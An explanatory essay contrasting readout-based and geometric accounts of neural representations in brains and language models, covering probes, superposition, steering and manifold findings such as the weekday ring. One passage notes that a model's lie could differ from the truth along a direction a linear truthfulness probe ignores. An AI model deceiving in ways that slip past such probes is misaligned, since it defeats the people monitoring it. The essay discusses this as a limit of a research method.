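# Geometry and Readout: Two Ways to Understand Neural Representations in Brains and Language Models

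## What activations, decoders and manifolds are

A neural representation is a pattern of activity, in a brain or an artificial neural network, that researchers take to stand for something, such as a face, a place in a maze, a word or a day of the week. Neuroscientists look for these patterns with electrodes and scanners. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how AI models arrive at their outputs, look for them inside language models, which are networks that learn to predict the next word of a text. The two groups have borrowed each other's methods for years and now share a disagreement about representations. Some describe a representation by what an observer can read from it, others describe it by the shape the activity forms, and a few doubt that neural activity is a code for anything.

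### Activity as a point in space

Suppose an experimenter records from 300 neurons while a rat runs a maze. At any moment, the recording is 300 numbers, one firing rate per neuron. One neuron's rate is a point on a line, two neurons' rates are a point on a plane, and 300 neurons' rates are a point in a 300-dimensional space. Nobody can picture that space, but distances and angles in it are calculated the same way as on a plane. *Neural and perceptual manifolds regarded geometrically* explains the idea in these steps and calls each point the "state" of the system, a term borrowed from physics.

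A language model yields the same kind of list. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has its own list of numbers, with 768 numbers in the smallest version of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. An activation vector is a list of the activity of every recorded neuron, or of every unit in a layer, for one input. Each activation vector is a point in a space called activation space.

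Researchers can record all of a model's activations, and the same input gives the same numbers each time. A brain recording captures only a small sample of the neurons, and repeating a stimulus gives a different point, so *Neural population geometry* (Chung and Abbott, 2021) describes each stimulus as corresponding to a cloud of points. In both cases, single neurons can't replace the whole list of values. Some units in a network do seem to track one recognisable concept, but many others have no clear meaning by themselves. *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) gives this as the reason for treating a layer as one vector.

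### What one can decode

A researcher who has collected a few thousand activation vectors can study them in two ways. One is to test what can be decoded from a vector without knowing anything else about the input. The other is to examine the shape the vectors form together, including which ones lie close to each other and whether they form clusters or a curve. In *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) present both as ways of studying a system's algorithms and representations. They note that decoding starts from a hypothesis about some property, whereas work on shape often starts from the data.

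An encoding model predicts activity from the input, and a decoding model estimates the input, or some property of it, from the activity. For a mercury thermometer, the encoding model gives the height of the column from the temperature of the room, and the decoding model gives the temperature from the height. Both models are tools for the researcher. In *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models*, Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) warn against treating a decoder that maps activity back to the stimulus as a model of what the brain does, because the brain's processing goes from the stimulus towards movement.

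A readout is the same thing as a decoder: any function that takes an activation vector and returns an estimate of some property of the input. The commonest kind is the linear readout, a weighted sum plus a constant,

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

where the x's are the activations and the researcher fits the w's and b. A teacher who counts the exam double and the homework once, and passes everyone above a certain mark, is using one. In Kriegeskorte and Douglas's example the x's are brain responses, and a threshold on the sum decides whether the subject was looking at a picture of a cat or of a dog. The researcher fits the weights on some trials and tests them on others. A single neuron could compute roughly such a sum over its own inputs, which is much of the appeal of the linear kind.

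Interpretability researchers call a readout trained on a network's activations a probe. The probe is separate from the network. If it succeeds, the activations contain the information it was trained to read out, in a form it can use, but the network itself may not use that information.

### Directions and dictionaries

A linear readout defines a direction in activation space, the one along which its score rises fastest. Many researchers think networks also store properties as directions. A feature is a property of the input that some researcher thinks a network represents. Its feature direction is the direction in which the activation vector moves as the property gets stronger. Similarly, a walker's latitude rises with every step north, however far east or west the walker is. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) includes "male versus female" and "English versus French" among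 its examples.

The linear representation hypothesis, which has several versions, is the claim that networks represent concepts as directions or flat subspaces (lines, planes and their higher-dimensional counterparts) of activation space. In a strict version, every representation lies along a one-dimensional line, and an activation vector is the sum of a few of these representations. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) sets out this version and disputes the first claim.

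*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction that stores a feature can be almost perpendicular to the direction that a probe should use to read it. The two have to line up closely only if both vectors also have a length near 1.

If all feature directions had to be perpendicular, a layer of 768 units could hold at most 768 features. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. The activation vector is f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …, where each v is a feature direction of length 1 and each f is the strength of that feature. We read off f₁ by taking the inner product of the whole vector with v₁ (multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up). The result is f₁ plus an error from every other active feature, such as f₂(v₁·v₂) from the second. The errors stay small if the overlaps are small and nearly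 all the features are zero at any one time. Bau's lecture describes experiments in which Nelson Elhage and others at the AI company Anthropic trained tiny networks on artificial features. Superposition appeared only when the features were rare and the network had a nonlinear step. Otherwise the network gave the most important features a dimension each and dropped the rest.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate model that researchers train to try to undo the packing. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Training balances keeping the sum close to the original vector against using few directions at once. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) criticizes the method for treating the direction as the basic unit and assuming that one dictionary works for the whole of activation space.

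### Shapes

Representational geometry consists of the distances and angles among the activation vectors that a set of inputs evokes. A representation manifold is a low-dimensional, usually curved set of points on which activation vectors lie as a concept varies. For example, a coast road curves across a two-dimensional map, but one number, the distance along the road, is enough to locate a car on it. Similarly, one number is enough to locate a point on a one-dimensional manifold, even in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

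Recordings from animals give the idea some support. *Distinct manifold encoding of navigational information in the subiculum and hippocampus* reports that, in rats in a maze, the joint activity of dozens of neurons took up only about three dimensions in one region of the hippocampus and about five in the neighbouring subiculum. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* reports that neural activity in mice on a figure-8 track traced a saddle-shaped surface matching the track's layout when the experimenters kept only the three directions along which the activity varied most.

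In mathematics, a manifold is a space that looks flat from close up, as the Earth's surface does. Chung and Abbott concede that neural data often fail to meet this strict definition, because the data are noisy and experimenters sample too few inputs. Researchers have a scatter of points and infer the curve or surface through them, so conclusions about its shape depend on whether that inference is sound.

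### Seven days on a circle

A small example shows how the two questions can have different answers. The seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, in calendar order. Monday is at (1, 0), the day k steps later is at (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7), and neighbours are 51.4° apart. The plane is the activation space of a layer with two units, and each day is one activation vector. Real models come close to this arrangement. Engels and colleagues found the days in order around a circle in several of them, and Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured gaps of 44° to 60° between neighbours.

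In the decoding example, the Monday probe has the weight vector (1, 0), which points at Monday, and returns "yes" when the weighted sum is above 0.8.

| Day | Angle from Monday | Weighted sum | Monday probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 | yes |
| Tuesday, Sunday | 51.4° | 0.62 | no |
| Wednesday, Saturday | 102.9° | −0.22 | no |
| Thursday, Friday | 154.3° | −0.90 | no |

The line where the sum equals 0.8 separates Monday from the other six days. Rotating the line separates each of the other days in the same way, so all seven yes/no probes work without error.

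The seven probes' labels show which day the input was, but not that Sunday is next to Monday. If the days were shuffled around the circle so that Monday sat between Thursday and Saturday, seven refitted probes would still identify every day perfectly. The same is true for all 360 ways of ordering seven names around a circle (counting rotations and mirror images as the same).

Comparing the probes' weight vectors, rather than their labels, still reveals the order of the days. Sunday's vector is 51.4° from Monday's, Thursday's is 154.3° from Monday's, and all the angles together recover the ring. An alternative that doesn't require probes is the Gram matrix, a table of the inner products of every pair of days. Its Monday row contains the weighted sums above, and the full matrix determines the figure up to rotation and reflection.

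We can read the ring off the probes here because the figure is symmetrical and has no noise, so each weight vector can point straight at its day. Real weight vectors don't reliably point this way. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe two measured channels that share noise, where only one carries signal. The best linear readout gives the channel without signal a large negative weight, because subtracting it cancels noise in the other channel. This tilts the weight vector away from the direction in which the stimuli differ.

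Two linear readouts, one for each coordinate, would have revealed the ring, because together they give a day's exact position and therefore its neighbours. Such a circle also lies in a flat plane, so Engels and colleagues call it linear in one sense and deny only that it reduces to separate one-dimensional features.

The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is at (0.05, 0.22), about 0.22 from the centre of the circle. The nearest days, Tuesday and Wednesday, are each 0.8 away, and all seven probes return "no". The shorter route around the circle from Monday to Thursday passes through Tuesday and Wednesday instead.

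The difference between the two routes matters for steering, which means changing a network's activations while it runs in order to change its output. To steer from Monday to Thursday, researchers usually add the average Thursday vector minus the average Monday vector. Adding the full difference moves the activations to Thursday, but adding half of it moves them into the empty middle of the ring, where none of the seven inputs puts them. Steering along the curve avoids the middle but assumes that the stretches between the days mean something. Gupta and colleagues doubt this for the weekdays because they found seven clusters with little in between.

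### What the dispute is about

Everyone can agree on the numbers in this example and still disagree about which of them describe the representation. The network may hold seven separable answers that happen to be arranged in a ring. Or the ring may be what the network has learned about weekdays, and each probe captures only a small part of it. It is also possible that neither description is very useful until someone has shown what the later layers do with the activity.

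A probe for truthfulness is typically a linear readout trained to separate truthful from deceptive behaviour. Anyone who relies on it assumes that the difference lies along one direction and that this direction stays the same in new situations. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which truthfulness and a model's refusal of a request each take up several dimensions. If those studies are right, a lie could differ from the truth in a direction that the probe ignores.

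Steering with a fixed vector assumes that the vector has the same effect wherever it is added, which is not true on the weekday ring. If the step from Monday to Thursday meant "three days later", adding it to Thursday would give Sunday. Instead it gives a point about 2.9 radii from the centre, far outside the circle. "Three days later" is a turn through 154°, and no single vector added to every day can produce a turn. Linear steering can fail in this way even when decoding works well. In the numerical tasks of *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), properties such as the mean of a model's predictions were decodable locally, but a purely linear account was still often inadequate. Neither good decoding nor a well-fitting curve shows that the system's output depends on the decoded direction or on the shape. Both camps need evidence of this causal use, which only an intervention can provide.

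Advocates of readout hold that a network represents whatever a simple decoder can extract from its activity, provided that the next stage of processing could apply that kind of decoder. Advocates of geometry hold that the representation is the distances, angles and curves among activation vectors, and that a list of successful decoders omits how the decoded things relate to one another. A third group criticizes the encoding framing, which describes neural activity as a code that carries a message about the input to a reader. These critics hold that decoders and shapes are both an outside observer's ways of describing the activity, and that researchers need to explain what the activity does.

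## The case for readout

Advocates of readout count a property as represented only if the next stage of processing could decode it. The retina shows why this condition is necessary. Its output cells carry all the information the visual system will ever have about an image, because later processing can lose information but can't add any. If carrying information about a face were enough to represent it, the retina would already represent the identity of every face in view, and the rest of the visual system would be unnecessary.

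### What a single neuron can extract

In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) quote a vision researcher who answers this puzzle by describing vision as a problem of format. The retina contains the information about the face, but scattered in a way that prevents any later neuron from using it directly to guide an action. The visual areas of the brain rearrange the information until a neuron can use it directly.

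A neuron receives signals through many synapses, some stronger than others. Roughly, it multiplies each input by the strength of the synapse, adds up the results and fires if the total is high enough. This is a linear readout with a threshold. So if a linear readout can extract a property from a group of neurons, a single neuron with suitable synapses from that group could extract it in one step. A property that needs a non-linear decoder would take more neurons and more steps to extract.

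Neuroscientists often call information explicit if a linear readout can extract it, and implicit if it is present but needs further processing. By this definition, an object's identity is implicit in the retina and becomes explicit at later stages of visual processing. In one experiment that Ritchie and colleagues cite, researchers could decode an object's identity and category from the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, one of the late stages, about 125 milliseconds after the image appeared.

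Considering a reader also helps to show which differences in activity matter. *High-Fidelity Coding with Correlated Neurons* (Azeredo da Silveira and Berry, 2014) models two pools of neurons, one that fires more for a target and one that fires more for a distracter. A reader that subtracts the second pool's spike count from the first's cancels any fluctuation the pools share, as in Kriegeskorte and Douglas's example of two noisy channels. In populations of fewer than a hundred model neurons, pairwise correlations of only 0.01 to 0.03 reduced the error rate by many orders of magnitude. An observer who recorded the neurons one at a time would miss this effect, because each cell is just as noisy with the correlations as without them.

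### The decoder's dictum

Brain-imaging researchers took up this argument in the 2000s. In a typical experiment, a volunteer lies in an fMRI scanner and looks at stripes that tilt one way or the other. The scanner measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Older analyses averaged the voxels in a region, and the average can be the same for both tilts. A decoding analysis keeps the voxels separate and fits a linear readout to them. If the readout predicts the tilt on new trials better than chance, the pattern of activity differs between the two stimuli.

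Researchers had identified one patch of the temporal cortex as a specialised module for faces. Haxby and colleagues left that patch out of their analysis and could still tell from activity in the surrounding cortex whether a volunteer was looking at a face.

Many researchers drew a stronger conclusion, that being able to decode information from a pattern of neural activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. Ritchie and colleagues call this the decoder's dictum and reconstruct the reasoning behind it as follows. Successful decoding shows that the information is present. If the brain uses a code, some decoder must be able to recover its content. A representation is a state that carries information in a format the system can use. Finally, a linear classifier is similar enough to a neuron that its success shows the format is usable.

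Because of this last premise, researchers avoided non-linear decoders. Naselaris and colleagues pointed out that a sufficiently powerful non-linear classifier could decode almost any feature from a brain region, including features the brain could not use, so nobody would accept the dictum for such a decoder.

Ritchie and colleagues argue that linear decoders have the same fault, and that the dictum is therefore false. A linear classifier finds whatever combination of inputs separates the conditions, and the researcher rarely knows what signal that combination reflects. For example, linear decoders can recover the orientation of the tilted stripes from fMRI of the primary visual cortex (V1). Neurons in V1 prefer particular orientations, and those with similar preferences sit together in columns, but the voxels are too coarse to resolve the columns. The decoder might be using small imbalances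 in the mix of columns that each voxel covers, a bias in how V1 maps the visual field, or activity caused by the edges of the stimulus. V1 does represent orientation, so the dictum leads to the right conclusion here, but the decoder may be using a signal that the brain never uses.

Ranking the visual areas V1 and V5/MT+ by how accurately motion can be decoded from them would get their roles backwards. Seymour and colleagues decoded visual motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and 65% from V5/MT+. Yet most neurons in V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion at all.

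Failure to decode is also hard to interpret. Dubois and colleagues compared fMRI with recordings from single neurons in the face-processing areas of macaques. In the areas nearest the front of the brain, the neurons clearly distinguished one face from another, but the fMRI decoder could not.

These cases weaken the dictum in brain imaging more than they weaken the argument about neurons, because no neuron receives a voxel as its input. An advocate of readout can therefore require that the decoder be linear and that its inputs be the activity of neurons that send signals to the next area. Such a decoder can't exploit blood flow or the placement of voxels, but it can still have weights that no real neuron has, because the researcher chose them to maximise accuracy.

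Behaviour provides a partial check on the weights. In two studies that Ritchie and colleagues describe, people categorised an image faster when the activity it evoked lay further from a linear classifier's decision boundary. This is what one would expect if the brain drew a similar boundary, but it is only a correlation. With all these restrictions, a successful decoder is decent evidence that the next stage could use the information, but finding out whether it does requires an intervention.

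### Defining a representation by what one can recover

Another way to defend readout is to define representation in terms of it, instead of treating readout as evidence for something else. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) do this in *Readout Representation*, which appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They argue against the causal view, on which an activation vector represents the input that caused it.

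The causal view has trouble explaining mistakes. Suppose someone looks at a rope and reports a snake. The rope caused the activity in the visual cortex, so on the causal view that activity represents a rope, which leaves the error unexplained. Dreams are harder to explain because no stimulus causes them. Yet researchers have trained decoders on people's waking brain activity and used them to recover some of what the same people dreamed.

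Onoo and colleagues write h for an activation vector and π for a readout, and define representation by

h represents s if and only if π(h) = s.

If the true signal was not s, then h misrepresents it. When the readout is the person's report, the activity represents a snake where there is none. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, where two equal lines look unequal, the activity likewise represents a difference in length that doesn't exist. A broken readout that gave "snake" for every signal would satisfy the formula too, so the definition of misrepresentation also requires the readout to be right about at least two different signals. On this account, a dreamed dog is a representation but not a misrepresentation, because there is no external input to misrepresent.

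Many different activation vectors can therefore represent the same thing. To see how many, the researchers computed the activation vectors of 64 photographs in VGG19, an image-recognition network. They added random noise to each vector, then searched for an image whose activation vector came as close as possible to the noisy one. They ran the search for 10,000 steps and produced the images with an untrained generator network, whose structure tends to suppress fine-grained artefacts.

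They measured the noise by correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between the original vector and the noisy one. At a distance of 0.7, the correlation is 0.3, and by their formula the noise has about ten times the variance of the activations. In the lower layers of VGG19, the recovered image was still within 0.1 of the original photograph on the same measure.

The largest distance at which recovery stays within that limit is what they call the representation size. It varies a great deal with depth:

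| Where the noise went in | Representation size |
| --- | --- |
| Pixels of the image (no VGG19) | 0.32 |
| VGG19, first block of layers | 0.81 |
| Second block | 0.78 |
| Third block | 0.73 |
| Fourth block | 0.40 |
| Fifth block | 0.11 |

The pixel row is a control that shows how much noise the generator can remove by itself. The figures for the first three blocks are far above it. Onoo and colleagues take their results as evidence that a network can form abstract categories without discarding the details of the input. The table supports this for the first half of the network. In the fifth block, where one would expect the most abstraction, a small amount of noise spoils the reconstruction. The fourth block's figure varied so much between images (a standard deviation of 0.30) that it is hard to generalize from it.

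The method gave mixed results on language models. It recovered the text almost perfectly from the lower layers of BERT and OPT-350m, two older models, at distances up to 0.7. With GPT-2 it did much better than chance but never came close to full recovery. In a smaller comparison of sixteen photographs, the eight that VGG19 classified correctly had larger representation sizes in the later layers than the eight it got wrong. Images of pure noise had a representation size of zero in every layer.

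A toy model with 100 artificial neurons suggests why recovery works so well. Each neuron responds most strongly to a particular position on a line, and the activation vectors for all positions form a curve in a 100-dimensional space. Random noise mostly pushes a vector off the curve rather than along it, so the nearest point on the curve still gives roughly the right position. Readout succeeds here partly because of the shape of the representation.

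The method also has far more computing power than any neuron, since it uses the whole network and takes thousands of steps, while a weighted sum takes one. Onoo and colleagues leave the choice of π open, and a different π can give the same activation vector a different content. Their definition explains how a representation can be wrong, but it needs an outside limit, such as linearity, to identify what the system has available. They note that they haven't yet tested the framework on brains.

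Other researchers have built similar methods for language models. *InversionView*, by Huang, Panwar and colleagues, equates the information in an activation vector with the set of inputs that produce similar vectors, and trains a decoder to generate members of that set. For example, if the generated texts all had the same subject but differed in tense, the vector would contain the subject and not the tense. *Rep2Text* (2025) passes the activation vector of a text's last token to a second language model, which writes out the text. On average, this recovered more than half of the information in 16-token passages. With longer passages, it lost more of the exact words but kept the meaning. However, some of the recovered words may be good guesses, based on what the second model had already learned about how sentences usually go.

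### Probes and control tasks

A probe is a much more restricted decoder. Work with probes flourished between 2016 and 2019 (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Researchers trained classifiers on the activations of language networks to find out whether they contained word classes, the roles of words in a sentence, or the sentence's length. They catalogued many kinds of information that the networks held, but Barez and colleagues add that researchers still need to be careful about what they conclude from its presence.

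One worry at the time was that a powerful probe could learn the task by itself. If it memorised that "dog" is a noun, for example, its accuracy would show little about the network. Researchers used control tasks to check for this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" was always a 4 and "run" was always a 2, and trained the same kind of probe to predict the labels. Nothing in the network's training would have led it to organise words by these labels, so the probe had to memorise them. Suppose one probe scores 96% on word classes and 90% on random labels, and a simpler probe scores 94% and 65%. The simpler probe is the better instrument despite its slightly lower accuracy on word classes, because less of its success can come from memorising.

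Keeping the probe linear serves the same purpose. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2019 study in which Hewitt and Manning used a linear probe to recover the distances between words in a sentence's grammatical tree. They chose a linear probe so that it couldn't learn to parse sentences on its own.

The main complaint about brain imaging doesn't apply to language models, because the probe and the next layer receive exactly the same numbers. The next layer also starts by computing weighted sums, which neurons in the brain do only approximately. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* quotes Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, who say linear features matter because a neuron in the next layer can select one in a single step, which it couldn't do if the feature were stored non-linearly.

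Linear probes can recover the state of the board from a small GPT model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Nanda and colleagues first tried to classify each stone as black or white, and their probes were right only 62 to 75% of the time. When they trained the probes to tell "my" stones from "your" stones, where "my" refers to the player about to move, accuracy in the fourth layer was 99%. The players take turns, so "mine" means black on one move and white on the next. A weighted sum that tracks "mine" therefore gets the colour right on black's turns and wrong on white's. When a probe fails, the researcher may only have picked the wrong property to test.

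### Four versions of the linear representation hypothesis

People often cite results like these in support of the linear representation hypothesis, but they use that name for at least four claims, and evidence for one is not always evidence for the others.

| Version | Claim | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Displacement | Changing a concept always moves the activation vector by the same difference | Word analogies, steering |
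| Linear readout | A weighted sum recovers the concept | Linear probes |
| Additive component | The whole activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by a strength | Sparse autoencoders |
| Subspace | The concept occupies a flat region, possibly of several dimensions | Weekdays in a plane |

The displacement version is the oldest. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", which suggests that adding one fixed vector turns male words into female ones. How far this generalises depends on the test. GloVe, a set of word vectors, reached 75% accuracy on one collection of analogies and less than 30% on a larger one. In the newer model LLaMA-2, Park and colleagues found consistent differences for gender, translation and country–capital pairs, but not for part–whole pairs. Steering works by adding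 a fixed vector, so its success also supports this version.

Linear probes support the readout version. Besides the Othello board, researchers have used them to recover the latitude and longitude of places, the release dates of books, the sentiment of film reviews and the political leaning of a text. A successful probe doesn't show that the concept is a fixed displacement, or that the rest of the activation vector breaks down into features in the same way.

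According to the additive version, the whole vector is a sum of directions. The main evidence for this comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because many of the directions they find make sense to people. Templeton and colleagues found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and increasing its strength made the model write about the bridge. But an SAE assumes the additive form, so it would return a list of directions even if the assumption were false. A more informative test is to measure how much of the original vector the sum reproduces. In practice, it reproduces much of the vector but not all of it.

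The ring of weekdays shows why the subspace version is worth keeping separate. Lee and colleagues count such circles as non-linear, but the ring lies in a flat plane. It therefore supports the claim that concepts occupy flat subspaces, even though it refutes the claim that every concept is one direction.

At the last layer of a language model, several of these versions come together. The model computes the probability of the next token from the inner product of the activation vector x with a stored vector u for each token. The log odds of "king" against "queen" are therefore

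log [P(king) / P(queen)] = x · (u_king − u_queen).

This is a linear readout that the network itself applies. Adding a vector to x shifts the log odds by a fixed amount, so measuring a concept and steering it are closely connected. Park and colleagues proved that, with a suitable inner product, the displacement between paired words, the probe and the steering vector all represent the same structure.

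Their proof holds only for the last layer, and most of the experimental successes come from the middle of the network. In one study that covered hallucination, refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness, probes and steering worked best at layer 15 of 28. Lee and colleagues regard this mismatch as an open problem. They also think Park and colleagues' finding that unrelated concepts have perpendicular directions is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks, because almost any two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

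How often facts appear in the training data may explain some of the successes and failures. Merullo and colleagues tested whether a linear function could turn a model's activation vector for a subject, such as a country, into its vector for a related object, such as the capital. This tended to work only when the two names often occurred together in the training data. It worked for country–capital pairs but not for company–CEO pairs, although earlier work had found that models learn both relations well. So a model can learn a fact that this type of linear readout can't recover.

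### How many features fit in a layer

Superposition lets us define more precisely the gap between storing a feature and reading it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves how many dimensions a layer needs for overlapping features to stay readable.

Suppose there are m possible features, of which at most k are active in any one text, with strengths between −1 and 1. Linear representation is the additive version of the hypothesis, x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ, where x is the activation vector, zᵢ is the strength of feature i and aᵢ is its vector. Linear accessibility is the further requirement that each feature have a probe vector bᵢ for which bᵢ · x is within a small error ε of zᵢ. The probe works if bᵢ · aᵢ is close to 1 and the interference, the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ · aⱼ) over all other active features j, is small.

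How many dimensions d are necessary depends on the decoder. If any decoder is allowed, d only has to grow like

k log(m/k).

This is a classical result from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing. The decoder looks through all the sets of strengths that would produce x and picks the one with the smallest total, which recovers the strengths exactly. If the decoder has to be linear, a d that grows like

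k² log m

is enough, and d must grow at least as fast as

(k² / log k) log(m/k).

We can derive the upper bound by choosing each entry of every aᵢ at random as +1/√d or −1/√d and using the same vectors as probes. Two such vectors have an inner product of around 1/√d, and the largest across all pairs is a few times √(log m / d). With k features active, the interference is at most k times this maximum. Keeping it below ε requires d to be proportional to k² log m / ε².

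For a million features, with ten active at once and an error below 0.5, the formula in the proof gives about 23,000 dimensions as sufficient. For a billion features, it gives about 34,000. With a million features but twenty active at once, it gives about 91,000. Adding features therefore requires relatively few extra dimensions, as long as few features are active together.

The lower bound shows that no choice of vectors does much better. The products bᵢ · aⱼ form an m × m table whose rank is at most d, the number of units in the layer. A large table with 1s on the diagonal and tiny numbers everywhere else must have a high rank, so if d is too small, some of the other entries must be sizeable. A counting argument from graph theory then shows that some probe overlaps noticeably with many features at once. If k of those features were active in a text and their overlaps had the same sign, the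 probe's error would exceed the permitted limit.

A layer can therefore be large enough for an unrestricted decoder but too small for linear probes. All its features would be present and stored as directions, but no set of weighted sums could read them all accurately. This is the same situation as in the retina, but here one can prove it. Giving each probe a bias and a standard activation function, so that it works like an artificial neuron, improves the bound by at most a constant factor.

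The theorem supports the linear hypothesis because it shows that the number of readable features can grow exponentially with the size of the layer. This is only a possibility result, and it doesn't establish that trained models store features this way. Also, a next layer with d₂ neurons computes only d₂ weighted sums, so it can't read out millions of features separately even if each is accessible.

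### The strong and the weak hypothesis

Lee and colleagues counted 2 new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Much of this work cites the hypothesis to justify a linear method, such as a probe or an SAE, without testing it. Their survey evaluates two forms of the hypothesis, following Smith (2024). In the strong form, networks represent all the features they use as linear directions, and in the weak form, they represent some features this way.

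They consider the strong form refuted, since it is a claim about all features and one clear exception is enough to disprove it. The weekday circles are one counterexample. Others are the spirals that several models form for the numbers in two-digit addition, and the nested, onion-like arrangement in which a small recurrent network stores the positions of tokens.

The weak form has the opposite problem of being almost impossible to refute. If a feature turns out to be non-linear, a defender can reply that the claim only covers some features. Evidence that one feature is linear also gives little reason to think the next one is. Even the two studies of "gender" in language models tested quite different things, one using pairs such as "king" and "queen" and the other using biased sentences about nurses. Researchers also have to establish the result again for each new model, because each has its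 own activation space.

Lee and colleagues propose that anyone claiming linearity should specify the model, layer, feature, data and error tolerance, and whether they mean only that a linear readout can recover the feature or also that the network uses it. By this standard, "mine or yours" is linearly represented in the fourth layer of the Othello model with a tolerance of 1% on the game records, but the same claim about "black or white" fails at any tolerance below 25%, even though anyone who knows whose turn it is can work out one property from the other.

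## The case for geometry

The seven weekday probes identified the day without error, but they would have done just as well if the days came in a different order. Advocates of geometry think the probes' labels omit most of what a network has learned about weekdays: that Tuesday follows Monday, that the week starts again after Sunday, and that Thursday is about as far from Monday as a day can be. Distances in activation space are a natural way to represent these facts.

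*The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay published in May 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire, compares shapes in activation space to the data structures of a computer program. Someone who didn't know what bits are could learn only so much about how a laptop sorts a list. One of the essay's examples is a curve of words ordered by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from words like "door" through near-rhymes like "car" to poor rhymes like "wire". A yes/no probe for rhyme would have to cut this scale somewhere, and would give different labels to similar-sounding words on either side of the cut. A graded readout would keep the order, but only for a scale that the researcher had already thought of.

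### How tuning curves trace a shape

In neuroscience, the argument starts from the tuning curve, a graph of one neuron's firing rate against some property of the stimulus. Many tuning curves are bell-shaped. The neuron fires most at its preferred value and less as the stimulus moves away from it. Neurons in the visual cortex prefer particular orientations of a line, and place cells in the hippocampus prefer particular spots in a room. If the neurons in a population differ only in their preferred values, the firing rate of neuron n for a stimulus x is

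yₙ(x) = K exp(−(x − αₙ)² / 2σ²),

where αₙ is the neuron's preferred value, σ is the width of the bell and K is the highest firing rate.

Three neurons that respond to the direction an animal's head is facing might prefer 0°, 120° and 240°. When the head is at 0°, only the first neuron fires strongly, so the activation vector lies near the first axis. As the head turns to 120°, the first neuron's rate falls and the second's rises, and the vector moves to the second axis. As the head keeps turning, the vector moves to the third axis and then back to the start, tracing a closed loop. The head's angle alone locates any point on the loop, even though the loop extends along all three axes.

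Narrower tuning makes the curve bend more. If each neuron responds to only a twentieth of the circle, any two directions further apart than that activate entirely different neurons, so their activation vectors are perpendicular. A curve that passes through twenty mutually perpendicular vectors can't lie close to a plane.

Most researchers look for structure in recordings with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the activation vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary next most, and so on. Researchers take the number of these principal components needed to cover, say, 95% of the variance as the dimension of the data. De and Chaudhuri (2023) call this number the linear dimension in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*. They prove that for two common families of population code, it can be far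 larger than the number of variables the neurons respond to.

One family consists of translation-symmetric codes, in which every neuron has the same tuning curve centred on a different value, as above. The covariance of two neurons then depends only on how far apart their preferred values are, so each row of the covariance table is a shifted copy of the row before. The Fourier transform of a single row, which splits it into waves of different frequencies, gives the variance along each principal component. The Fourier transform of a narrow bell is a wide bell, so narrow tuning spreads the variance over many components. For a circular variable, the linear dimension at 95% is

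L ≈ 1.96 / (√2 πσ) ≈ 0.44 / σ,

with σ measured as a fraction of the circle. A width of 0.05 gives about 9 dimensions and a width of 0.01 gives about 44, for a loop on which one number locates every point.

When neurons respond to several variables, the components correspond to combinations of frequencies, and the number of combinations that matter grows exponentially with the number of variables. For broadly tuned neurons that respond to eight variables, PCA would need more than 600,000 components to cover 95% of the variance.

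The other family is multiplicative codes, in which a neuron's firing rate is a product of separate factors. For example, attention can scale a neuron's response to a stimulus up or down. In these codes, the linear dimensions of the factors roughly multiply, so five factors that need three components each would need about 243 components together. The dimensions multiply even if each neuron responds to most stimuli.

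A researcher who ran PCA on such a population could easily conclude that it had no simple structure. But the proofs concern only methods that fit a flat subspace to the data, and a linear decoder may work well on the same activity. De and Chaudhuri acknowledge that PCA has often succeeded on real recordings. They suggest that many laboratory tasks are too simple to bring out the extra dimensions, and that some regions, such as the motor cortex, may use other kinds of code. Their theory applies most naturally to sensory areas and to the hippocampus, where a place cell can fire in less than 1% of a large environment.

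### A ring in the brain

De and Chaudhuri describe head-direction cells as a mild case, because the tuning is broad and there is only one variable. The activity of these cells also forms one of the clearest shapes anyone has recorded. In 2019, Chaudhuri and another group of colleagues fitted a shape to the activation vectors of head-direction cells in mice, without using any measurement of where the mice were facing. The vectors formed a one-dimensional ring. Position on the ring matched the direction of the head, and equal turns of the head covered equal lengths of the ring. The ring was also present during REM sleep.

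Grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced spots as an animal crosses a floor, produce a more elaborate shape. Gardner and colleagues (2022) recorded hundreds of them at once in rats and found that their joint activity lay on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, whether the rats were awake or asleep. The firing pattern repeats in two directions across the floor, so moving far enough in either direction returns the population to its starting state.

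In the mouse study, the shape revealed a circular variable before anyone had supplied one, whereas a decoder would have needed labels for it.

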